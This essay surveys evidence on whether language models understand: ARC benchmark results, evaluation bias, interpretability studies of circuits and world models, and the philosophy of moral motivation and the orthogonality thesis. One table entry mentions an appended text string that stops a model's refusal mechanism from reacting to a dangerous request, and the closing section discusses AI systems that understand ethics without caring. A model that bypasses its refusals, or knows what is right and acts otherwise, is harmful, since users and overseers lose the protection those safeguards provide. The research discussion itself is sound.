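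Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, looked for shortcuts without relying on stated rules. They generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts and gave each one ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. Partial rules that work on some grids and fail on others would be expected to produce this gap.

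Some of the failures were probably slips. A system that always had the right rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would complete all ten in only 60 per cent of puzzles. But slips at a steady rate can't explain the whole result. A system that slipped often enough to complete only 23 per cent of sets would still get about 86 per cent of grids right, while Qwen got 63 per cent.

Another of their results suggests that three examples are often too few to determine a rule. A small network trained from scratch on three examples of each puzzle solved all ten test grids in 2 per cent of puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it did so in 58 per cent, more than any of the large models. The large models had only three examples of each puzzle, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system is better at grasping rules. But it shows that a system can produce partial rules because it lacks evidence rather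 than ability.

### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

Reasoning models have come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1, on which AI systems did poorly for years. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the tests, released ARC-AGI-3, where the solver has to act in unfamiliar interactive environments instead of filling in a single grid. People can solve all of these environments. The foundation reported a best AI score of 0.50 per cent at release, from Claude Opus 4.6. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The low score in March therefore did not show a lasting limit of language models.

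The opposite inference, that models now understand what they didn't in March, also needs care. *PotARCin* mentions reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 trained on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Practice on similar material can teach a system to understand, as it does with people, but it can also teach habits that suit one type of test. If such habits raised the pass rate of models that don't understand from 10 to 60 per cent, a pass would be much weaker evidence of understanding than before. Keeping the test items private prevents a model from memorising them, but not from learning habits that work on that type of test.

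On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, up from 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. The model was the same, but the foundation got the higher score with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, which is the text a model has available at each step.

The two scores are for different systems, the model in a standard setting and the model with OpenAI's software. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models, but 99.9 per cent matters more to a customer who uses OpenAI's features. If the software mostly stores what the model has already worked out, it is like a notebook, and writing down part of a proof doesn't count against a mathematician's understanding of it. If the software also selects what to keep, it does part of the work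 of solving the task. Giving other models the same features would be a useful next test. If they all improved as much, the standard harness had probably been lowering their scores.

### When the fault lies with the test

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers readily suspect a language model has passed a test without the competence it is meant to measure, but seldom suspect that a model has failed despite having that competence. A nervous student can likewise fail an exam on material she knows well.

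One cause of such failures is an extra demand unrelated to the ability being tested. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or check which one the model gives a higher probability. Millière and Rathkopf report that the second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to judge sentences. Another cause is too little computation. A model that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps. *PotARCin* ran most of its models at low reasoning effort to save money and time, so some of their failures might disappear with more effort.

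Failing a test is weaker evidence that a system lacks understanding if an awkward format also causes systems that understand to fail. In an invented example, a system has a 50 per cent probability of understanding before the test. If 95 per cent of systems that understand pass, and 10 per cent of the others do, a failure lowers that probability to 5 per cent. If an awkward format means that only half of the systems that understand pass, and the others pass at the same rate as before, a failure lowers it only to 36 per cent.

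Researchers disagree about whether letter puzzles show that language models can reason by analogy. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves on two places. In 2023 Webb and colleagues showed that a language model could match average human performance on puzzles of this kind. Lewis and Mitchell then found that models did worse with a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet requires counting places in a list, which the models did badly without a program to help them. People also have to keep track of places, but they can look back at the alphabet.

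This reply is good because it makes a prediction. If counting is the obstacle, a model that can count reliably should do well with the scrambled alphabet. Without such a prediction, anyone could blame any failure on the test rather than treat it as evidence against the model.

Researchers also often test people under better conditions than models. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that researchers may dismiss people's mistakes as slips while expecting near-perfect scores from models. For example, people got 27 per cent of the grids wrong in the ConceptARC study, but researchers did not conclude that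 people don't understand "inside" and "outside".

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise the assumption that a model's method is inferior if people don't use it. If a model adds numbers in an unfamiliar way that works for all numbers, it can add. This seems right. Claude's rule for finding the middle colour is flawed because it gives the wrong answer for 5, 2, 8, not because people wouldn't think of it. Better test conditions wouldn't change that, so their objection excuses some failures but doesn't make a shortcut count as competence.

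### Mitchell's case for better experiments

Melanie Mitchell, who worked on both studies by Beger's team, thinks researchers don't yet have adequate methods for measuring what machines can do. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, and sets out six principles for doing so. She treats the horse that seemed to do sums as a warning. She also told WBUR's *Brainwaves* that "thinking" is not really a scientific term, which is a reason to test narrower abilities.

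Psychologists can't ask a baby or a crow to explain its answer, so they change one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. Pfungst did this with the horse Clever Hans. Millière and Buckner similarly advise experimenters who test language models to specify the ability they are testing and what else the task demands, use new material, and control conditions carefully enough to rule out superficial cues.

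The tests above would need some fairly simple additions. People could attempt the ConceptARC puzzles with digits instead of colours, and models could attempt them with the colour codes shuffled. People could also do the tasks given to models in the Potemkin study. These experiments would be cheap compared with training a model, and each could change the conclusion.

The comparison with babies and animals is limited because a language model, unlike a baby, may have trained on the published test, its answers and the papers that discuss its flaws. A control that works on one model may therefore not work on the next, so experimenters need new material far more often for models than for babies.

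## What happens inside a model when it answers

Researchers can record every number inside a language model while it answers a question, change some of those numbers, and ask the question again. They can't study a baby or a crow this way. The field that uses these methods, *mechanistic interpretability*, tries to work out the steps by which a neural network gets from its input to its output. Its results matter most for the model-based account of understanding, which is hard to apply unless researchers can identify a system's internal procedures.

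### Features, connections and circuits

Each layer of a language model takes a token's vector as input and adds its results to that vector, which later layers then use. The vector is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and models seem to represent many concepts as directions in this space. Researchers call such a direction a *feature*, and a feature is more active the further the point lies in that direction.

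A model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Researchers call this crowding *superposition*. It causes interference, because a point far along one direction is also a little way along neighbouring directions.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It reaches its highest values only for text or pictures about that bridge, so it isn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

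That shows only that the feature is correlated with the bridge. A network's internal state can carry information that the rest of the network never uses, so researchers also need a causal test. Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally answers that it has none, but it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can also suppress a feature and see whether the answer changes. In a good experiment, they compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size, since any large enough disturbance may alter an answer.

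Two features are *connected* when activating one makes the other more or less active. A connection between the features for Michael Jordan and basketball stores one fact, which lets a model complete "Michael Jordan plays". A *circuit* is a set of parts, usually spread over several layers, that together carry out a procedure. Unlike a single stored fact, a circuit can handle cases that never appeared in training.

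A component of a model may help produce an answer even if suppressing it leaves the answer unchanged. GPT-2, for example, completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using components that copy the right name. When researchers suppress one of these components, others in later layers take over, so the answer can stay the same.

### A network that stopped memorising

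One of the first circuits that researchers fully worked out does a simple kind of addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a late jump *grokking*. The network had begun as something like LOOK-UP and turned into something like EQUATION, but nobody could have seen this from its answers to the training sums alone.

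To see how it worked, take a number *a* and turn it into the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past a full turn takes care of starting again at 0. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

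It then gives every possible answer *c* a score based on

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which has its maximum value, 1, when *c* is the right answer.

With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. The network therefore uses several circles at once, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, because all five waves peak there, and the number next to it scores about −2. The waves largely cancel at other numbers.

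Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's predictions clearly worse, while removing everything except the five reduced its prediction error by 70 per cent. Both results would be hard to explain if the circles existed only in the researchers' description.

They also tracked the circuit during training. The network memorised its training sums for the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the circuit over the next 8,000, while its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. That accuracy jumped only after a penalty on large weights had begun to remove the memorised answers. A behavioural test during those 8,000 passes would therefore have suggested that the network had only memorised its sums, although a general method was already forming.

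Other networks don't always add this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for this task. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the same circle-based trigonometry in a network that adds numbers shown as images.

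Queloz and Beckmann report a more surprising case from a general language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Asked which month comes eight months after June, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. In 2026 Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in a single layer, which the model also uses for weekdays, hours and plain sums. These neurons treat numbers as positions on circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. On the circle with 5 positions, 14 falls in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but on the circle with 20 positions all four fall in different places.

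### From symptoms to a diagnosis

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied similar methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. In one experiment, they gave it a text about a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The text stops just before naming the one other symptom to ask about. The model's first choice was "visual disturbances" and its second was protein in the urine.

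Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that the text never mentions. As Queloz and Beckmann explain, the model could have reached them in two ways. It could have gone straight from the words in the text to "visual disturbances", because medical writing often mentions the two together. Or it could have gone from the symptoms in the text to pre-eclampsia, and from there to its other symptoms.

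Single neurons didn't help much in deciding between these, because most respond to a mixture of unrelated things. So the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's computation using units that mostly represent one thing each. They calculated how much each unit contributed to activating later ones, drew the contributions as a graph, and kept only the most important of its millions of lines. The main path to "visual disturbances" ran through units for pre-eclampsia. Units for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system, were also active.

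When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's first choice changed to asking about decreased appetite, a sign of bile disorders. This is good evidence that the features helped cause the original answer. The new answer also made medical sense, which makes it less likely that the suppression had simply damaged the model.

The experiment covers only one patient, though. It also changed the model rather than the patient's details, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to different facts. One could test that by describing the woman as having normal blood pressure and checking whether the pre-eclampsia features become less active. A doctor deciding whether to trust the model would want results from a range of patients, including some with unusual symptoms.

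### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same research examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer at about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the answer ends in 5. Neither path can do the sum alone, but together they give 95.

The estimate can be rough. If the model chooses the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate, any estimate between 90 and 100 gives the right answer. An estimate of 89 would give 85. So the two paths can be reliable together even though the first is usually a little wrong and the second carries no information about size.

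When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but Claude had used a different one. A model can therefore explain correctly how to do a sum while misdescribing how it did the sum itself.

Similarly, a person who knows by heart that 6 × 7 is 42 may explain the answer by adding six sevens. We wouldn't say that she doesn't understand multiplication, but she can usually add the sevens if she has to. We can test whether Claude can also use the school method it describes by asking it to work through new numbers step by step.

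### Othello and the streets of Manhattan

A language model may also need to track a changing situation, such as the position in a game. Researchers disagree about how to tell whether a network has a *world model*, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and that the network uses.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues published a study of Othello-GPT, the usual name for transformers they trained to predict the next move in transcripts of the board game Othello. Nearly all the predicted moves were legal. The researchers could also recover the position on the board with a *probe*, a simple program used to read a particular fact from a network's internal state.

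Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that making legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all the columns are full. A program that chooses columns at random uses no information about the board, yet its choices are legal more than 99 per cent of the time because columns are rarely full.

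They propose two stricter tests, *compression* and *distinction*. Compression requires a network to allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. Distinction requires that, when two sequences lead to different positions, the network recognize which continuations are legal in only one of them. An Othello network trained on championship games did badly on both tests, while one trained on artificially generated games did well. The earlier tests had rated the two networks about equally. When the researchers forced unusual moves on them, the championship network failed immediately, while the other produced almost perfect games.

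Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, without a map. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some variation, and a third from random walks. They almost always predicted legal turns, and the first usually found the shortest route. But even the one trained on random walks scored only 0.50 out of 1 for compression.

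The researchers also drew the street map implied by the third network's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they took correct routes and added random errors at the network's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one. The researchers then tested detours by replacing three-quarters of the third network's turns with the legal turns it rated least likely. It completed 51 per cent of its routes correctly, compared with 99 per cent without detours. They concluded that the networks were far from having recovered the street map.

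In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the network trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion. They found a feature for almost every intersection. To test whether the network used these features, they subtracted the one for the taxi's actual position and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the turn that would have been right from the new position in 93 per cent of 200 trials. It never chose that turn without the change, and did so in 8 per cent of trials with random intersection features.

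They also looked for a representation of the streets in the network. When they activated an intersection's feature and gave the network a turn, the feature for the correct next intersection grew most in 77 per cent of cases and was among the top five in 93 per cent. Another part of the network represents the direction of the destination. When they suppressed this part, the turns were still legal, but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

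According to Beckmann and colleagues, the errors arise when the network stops representing the taxi's position correctly. It encodes more than 4,500 intersections in a fairly small part of its internal space. Long rides that are still far from their destination were very rare in training, and on these the signal for the current position weakens and noise increases. The feature for a wrong intersection can then outweigh the correct one, and the network picks a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's position. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar features, so the network often still picks a legal turn when it confuses two intersections.

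This would explain why adding random errors to correct routes produced a much better map. The network's errors come from confusing particular places under particular conditions, so they are not spread randomly over its turns. The compression test is also in doubt. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network had the taxi in the right place at the end of both routes. Yet 94 of those pairs failed the test, because the continuations were difficult.

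As a further check, they strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn. The share of rides without illegal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, which eliminated about two-thirds of the failures. With detours, the success rate rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, which eliminated about a quarter. Poor tracking of position is therefore a cause of the errors, but either it is not the only one or this repair is too crude to correct it fully.

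The other two taxi networks look quite different inside. The table uses figures from Beckmann and colleagues. "Intersections" is the share of intersections they could identify from the network's internal state with at least 90 per cent accuracy. "Streets" is the share of legal turns for which a probe predicted the right next intersection.

| Training routes | Compression score | Intersections | Streets |
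|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 13% | 24% |
| Shortest with variation | 0.05 | 17% | 12% |
| Random walks | 0.52 | 99.6% | 89% |

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for the first two networks, or at least nobody has found a good map in them. The low figures may partly reflect the method, because with a different probe Vafa and colleagues could read the taxi's position in these networks more than 90 per cent of the time. The network trained on random walks does fail on unfamiliar rides, as they said, but they were wrong to infer that it lacked a faithful map. An engineer who wanted to fix those failures would need to know about the map.

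### Understanding as sound circuitry

In 2025, Beckmann and Queloz built a theory on findings like these that distinguishes three kinds of understanding. A model has *conceptual* understanding of the Golden Gate Bridge if a feature unites the many ways the bridge can appear. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding if its connections reflect facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and change when the facts do. *Principled* understanding requires a circuit that replaces many separate facts with a general procedure, as in the network that learned to add.

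Under the definition in their 2026 paper, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its output comes from *sound circuitry* for the task. Circuitry here means any combination of features, connections and circuits. It is sound to the degree that its states correspond, and not by accident, to the parts of the subject that matter for the task and to how those parts depend on one another. The computation must also use this correspondence, so that it would reliably give correct results over a stated range of cases if nothing interfered. There must also be independent grounds for interpreting the states as being about those parts of the subject.

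The definition sets four conditions, and a model can fail any of them.

| Sound circuitry must be | What goes wrong otherwise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| present | The model has no suitable procedure | A network that has only memorised its sums |
| recruited | The procedure exists but stays inactive | A added string of text keeps a model's refusal mechanism from responding to a dangerous request |
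| correctly recruited | The procedure is active but works on the wrong case | The taxi network applies its map to the wrong intersection |
| in control | Other mechanisms outweigh it | A circuit for judging logical form loses to mechanisms that respond to content |

In the last example, models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, such as "all vegetations are institutions". An active circuit correctly classified the argument's form, but it did not determine the answer. Queloz and Beckmann also mention a study of balancing brackets, in which strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

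They call the accuracy and generality of a model's circuitry the *depth* of its understanding. Its *hold* is how reliably that circuitry activates when it should and determines the output. Suppose one model has a method of adding that works for all numbers but uses it only 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise answers wrongly. Another always uses a rule that works for 70 per cent of the numbers on the test. Both score 70 per cent, but the first has deep understanding with a weak hold, and the second has shallow understanding with a firm hold. The first may only need training in when to use its method, while the second needs to learn a better one.

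### Many mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann think people misjudge language models because they expect understanding to have one location. This expectation usually works well enough for humans, since someone who can do something can usually also explain it and spot mistakes in it. But a language model often runs several mechanisms in parallel, which may support, replace or contradict one another. Queloz and Beckmann call this *polyphony*. For instance, when Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, one mechanism goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while another goes directly from Dallas to Austin.

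The *localisation fallacy* is the mistake of concluding that a model doesn't understand some cases of a task because a sound circuit found for that task is inactive in them. The model may be handling those cases with another sound circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes twenty searches in GPT-2 for a small set of connections sufficient for a task. The searches found several sets with little overlap.

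The *heuristic exclusion fallacy* is concluding that a model lacks understanding because its answer depends partly on a rule of thumb. A teacher could reasonably conclude this about a pupil who adds whenever he sees the word "more". But Claude's rough estimate for 36 + 59 is a useful part of a method that works, even though it would be a poor method on its own.

Both warnings are sound, but they don't show that a second circuit or a useful partner exists in any given case. Queloz and Beckmann themselves describe a version of GPT-2 that reliably sorted film reviews into positive and negative. It relied partly on the names of actors who had appeared in good or bad reviews, and changing a name often reversed the result. So finding that a model uses a rule of thumb is still a reason to doubt its understanding until someone shows what corrects the rule's errors.

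The definition also lets us describe GPT-4o's failure with rhymes in the Potemkin study more exactly. The model explained the ABAB pattern correctly, then used "soft" to end a line that should have rhymed with "out", and then correctly judged that the two words don't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues took results like this to show an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model could use the relevant principles to explain the pattern and judge the result. Behaviour alone can't show whether the model had no circuitry for writing rhymes, or had circuitry that stayed inactive, worked on the wrong word or was overridden by other mechanisms.

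Whichever it was, the four conditions were not all met when the model wrote "soft", so by their definition it did not understand what it was doing. The disagreement is about the model's explanation of the rhyme scheme. If the explanation came from sound circuitry, the model understood the scheme for the purpose of explaining it. If it was a memorised definition, Mancoridis and colleagues' description fits better. The model's correct judgment that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme slightly favours Queloz and Beckmann, because a memorised definition of ABAB would not be enough to tell whether two particular words rhyme.

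### From small networks to large ones

The most complete explanations come from the smallest systems. Nanda and colleagues studied a network with one layer that did one task. They report that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits for harder problems. The taxi network is much bigger, with 1.5 billion weights, but its world has a fixed set of intersections and exact rules for moving between them, whereas nothing in medicine or conversation is so well defined.

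Findings about larger models tend to be coarser. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, studied five models by removing layers and replacing internal states, among other methods. They found that Llama3.3-70B processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. This shows roughly where the processing happens, but not what steps lead to a diagnosis.

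Queloz and Beckmann answer that if a small transformer can form a general procedure, a large one should be able to as well, and they cite evidence that larger models tend to generalise better. This is a good reply to anyone who says that predicting text can't produce such procedures. They accept that it doesn't show that a given large model has one for a given task. Researchers can therefore use their definition to work out what to look for in the newest models long before anybody can apply it to most of those models' answers.

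### Approximate methods

The graph in the diagnosis study describes the second, imitating network more directly than it describes Claude. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper on the method, calls the imitating network a "replacement model" and says it approximates parts of the original. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains how researchers can add the difference between the two models back in, so that the replacement's calculation on a particular text matches the original's. But this added difference has no interpretation, and it may contain some of the original model's calculation.

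A replacement could also produce the right outputs by a different route than the model does. The suppression test is some evidence against this, because the model's answer changed as the graph predicted. It is weaker evidence that the graph is complete. If another path also led to "visual disturbances", suppressing the pre-eclampsia features might still change the model's first choice.

### Reading meaning into numbers

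Researchers name features after looking at what activates them, and a name like "pre-eclampsia" may suggest more than the evidence supports. Queloz and Beckmann point out that "the" pre-eclampsia feature is several features with slightly different contents, which the researchers grouped because they play a similar role. With a different grouping, the graph might look less like a doctor's reasoning.

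Researchers' findings also depend on their mathematical tools. Networks had seemed to use a much messier procedure for multiplication modulo a prime number than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was because researchers had analysed multiplication with a transformation suited to addition. A transformation suited to multiplication revealed a simple procedure, in which the network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. So a network that looks disorderly may be using an orderly procedure that nobody has found yet.

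Researchers can also make the opposite error. If they try enough transformations, they may find a pattern that the network doesn't use. Controls help rule this out. When Vafa and colleagues applied a probe to an untrained transformer, it found the taxi's position only 10 per cent of the time, so the probe alone could not explain the results from the trained ones. Causal tests help more, because altering a pattern that the network doesn't use would not move the taxi.

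Neither check determines what the states are about. The network that adds modulo 113 would work the same way if its inputs stood for positions on a dial. Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge this problem by requiring independent grounds for an interpretation, but someone still has to supply those grounds. For a language model, they might come from how it learned its words or how it responds to pictures, but people who reject those as sources of meaning will not accept that the circuitry is about pre-eclampsia.

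### A collection of rules of thumb

Some researchers see no general method in the same kind of evidence. Queloz and Beckmann cite a 2025 paper by Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded from studying arithmetic that language models use a "bag of heuristics". In Llama-3, Nikankin's group found many small rules that each apply only to a limited range of numbers. This is hard to reconcile with the single calculator of 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues described in a closely related model. Both findings could be partly right if the models use a general method for some sums and narrow rules for others, or if the calculator looks like a set of narrow rules when researchers examine its neurons one at a time.

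Queloz and Beckmann could count a collection of rules as sound if the rules correct one another, but that standard comes close to counting LOOK-UP as sound too. With enough entries, LOOK-UP is also a collection of narrow rules that gives correct results over a stated range. Their best answer is that LOOK-UP's entries don't represent how distance depends on time, so its circuitry is shallow at most. Claude's two paths for addition are better than that, because the last digits of any two whole numbers determine the last digit of their sum. The size estimate is weaker. It has to be accurate to within about 5 whether the sum is 95 or 95,000, and if it relies on stored examples of small sums, the method should start to fail as the numbers get longer.

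A pocket calculator raises the opposite difficulty for Queloz and Beckmann's definition. Its circuitry for addition is accurate, general and always active, and it determines the output, yet few people would say that a calculator understands sums. Queloz and Beckmann offer their definition as a way to decide when to trust AI models, and we can certainly trust the calculator. They could add that it understands only one narrow task, which doesn't include explaining addition or noticing when a problem calls for it. That is reasonable, but it means that meeting the definition for a single task is a smaller achievement than the word "understands" usually suggests.

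## Understanding what people value and caring about it

A model could have perfectly sound circuitry for working out what a patient wants and still do nothing to help the patient. Some people expect very capable systems to be different, for roughly this reason:

1. A capable enough AI system will understand what is good, or at least what people want.
2. Understanding this motivates whoever has it to act on it.
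3. So a capable enough AI system will be benevolent.

The second premise is false when applied to what people *want*. A con artist may understand very well that a lonely widower wants company, and use this to rob him. Philosophers who defend a similar premise usually mean understanding what is *good*, and that version has been debated since Plato.

### Knowing what is good and doing something else

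People often say that they knew it would be better to stop drinking but gave in to pleasure. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that this can't be what happened. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the good is the same as the pleasant. "He did what was bad because pleasure overcame him" then means "he did what was bad because the good overcame him", which Socrates finds absurd. He concludes that the drinker misjudged how much pleasure and pain the drink would bring. Tonight's pleasure looks larger than tomorrow's pain because it is nearer. If the drink brings 10 units of pleasure and 30 of pain, someone who really knew this would refuse it.

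On this view, people who know what is good always do it, so the second premise would be true. But Socrates assumes that everyone pursues the greatest pleasure they can see. A calculator that worked out 10 − 30 = −20 would not refuse a drink, because it wants nothing.

Aristotle objected in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates' view plainly conflicts with how people seem to behave. He accepted that people act against what they know, and asked in what sense they know it. He compared them to a drunk who recites the verses of Empedocles, and to students who can string together the phrases of a new subject but don't yet know it. He therefore partly agreed with Socrates that desire does not overcome knowledge in the full sense. The comparison fits language models well, since their correct sentences about ethics may show no more understanding than the drunk's verses do.

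David Hume gave the classic argument against the second premise in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He held that reason can discover what is true and how to get what one desires, but cannot create the desires themselves. Someone who believes a rope would save a drowning man will throw it if she wants him to live, but the same belief gives her a reason to hide it if she wants him dead. However many true beliefs a system has, then, it will not be benevolent unless it also has the right desires.

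Hume also thought that moral judgements motivate people, and he concluded from this that they can't come from reason alone. On this view, a system that has only learned all the facts has not yet made a moral judgement.

### Internalism and the amoralist

*Motivational internalism* is the view that judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Michael Smith defends a qualified version in *The Moral Problem* (1994):

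if a person judges that it is right to do A, then either she is motivated to do A or she is practically irrational.

Smith's main evidence is that, in good and strong-willed people, motivation changes when moral judgement does. Suppose a woman intends to vote for one party until a friend convinces her that voting for the other would be right. Normally, she will then want to do that. Externalists, who deny a necessary connection between moral judgement and motivation, can say that she has a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith objects that this gives good people the wrong motive, because a good person who helps a friend cares about the friend and not just about doing the right thing.

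David Brink defends externalism in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) with the example of an amoralist, who agrees that stealing from the poor is wrong but sees no reason to care. If such a person is conceivable, moral judgement doesn't necessarily motivate. Internalists often reply that she only means that other people call stealing wrong, but Brink sees no reason why she must mean that. Smith compares her to someone blind from birth who uses an instrument to apply colour words correctly. People disagree about whether the blind person has fully mastered the concept of red, so correct use of "wrong" can't settle whether the amoralist makes genuine moral judgements.

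A language model that writes "that would be cruel" raises the same problem. An externalist can call this a moral judgement made without any motivation to act on it, and an internalist can call it a report of how people use the word "cruel". Neither description lets us predict whether the model will be cruel when it has the chance.

Even if internalism were true, it would only weakly support the hopeful argument. On Smith's version, a system that isn't motivated by its moral judgments would be practically irrational, but it could still harm people. The motivation may also be too weak to determine behavior, as when someone who sincerely thinks lying is wrong lies to get a job.

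### Understanding that includes the motive

John McDowell ties understanding much more closely to caring. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he treats kindness as a way of seeing what a situation requires. To adapt one of his examples, a kind person at a party sees a shy guest standing alone, and this is enough to explain why she goes over. For McDowell, someone who notices that the guest is shy but feels no inclination to help has not fully seen what the kind person sees, because full moral understanding includes the motivation to act.

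That makes the second premise true, but it makes the first much harder to establish.

| What "understands what is good" means | Will capable systems have it? | Does it motivate? |
|---|---|---|
| Can tell which acts are good, and explain why, in new cases | Probably | Not necessarily, if amoralists are possible |
| Sees situations as a good person does, and is motivated accordingly | Unknown without evidence about motivation | Yes, by definition |

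The argument is valid only if both premises use the phrase in the same sense. Good answers to ethical questions are evidence of the understanding in the first row. To show that a system has the understanding in the second row, one would have to show that it is motivated to do good, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

McDowell denies that anyone could write down rules for applying a word like "kind", and says that applying it to new cases requires a grasp of the concern behind it. But according to *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), an outsider has to try to make sense of a community's concern and need not share it. An anthropologist, for example, can learn to apply a community's idea of honour without wanting to live by it. Success with unfamiliar cases is therefore weaker evidence of kindness than it would be if only people who shared the concern could achieve it.

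### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence and final goals are independent, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. "More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a very simple system to represent.

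The thesis is about which combinations are possible. It doesn't cover which are likely, or how hard it would be to build a system with a particular goal.

*Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supports the thesis with an example about tiny titanium cubes. A man who has to sell as many cubes as possible to feed his family works out how to make them efficiently, and keeps going even though cubes are boring. Another mind could make the same calculations with no family to feed, because its actions depend directly on which plan produces the most cubes. That mind might be better than any human at working out which action is most moral, and get full marks in an ethics exam, without using the result to decide what to do. It could also predict exactly which jokes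 people will find funny without being amused.

This is a good argument that such a mind is possible, provided that planning ability can be separated from the goal. Someone who agrees with McDowell can say that the cube-maker lacks full moral understanding, but the orthogonality thesis is about skill at planning, which the cube-maker has plenty of.

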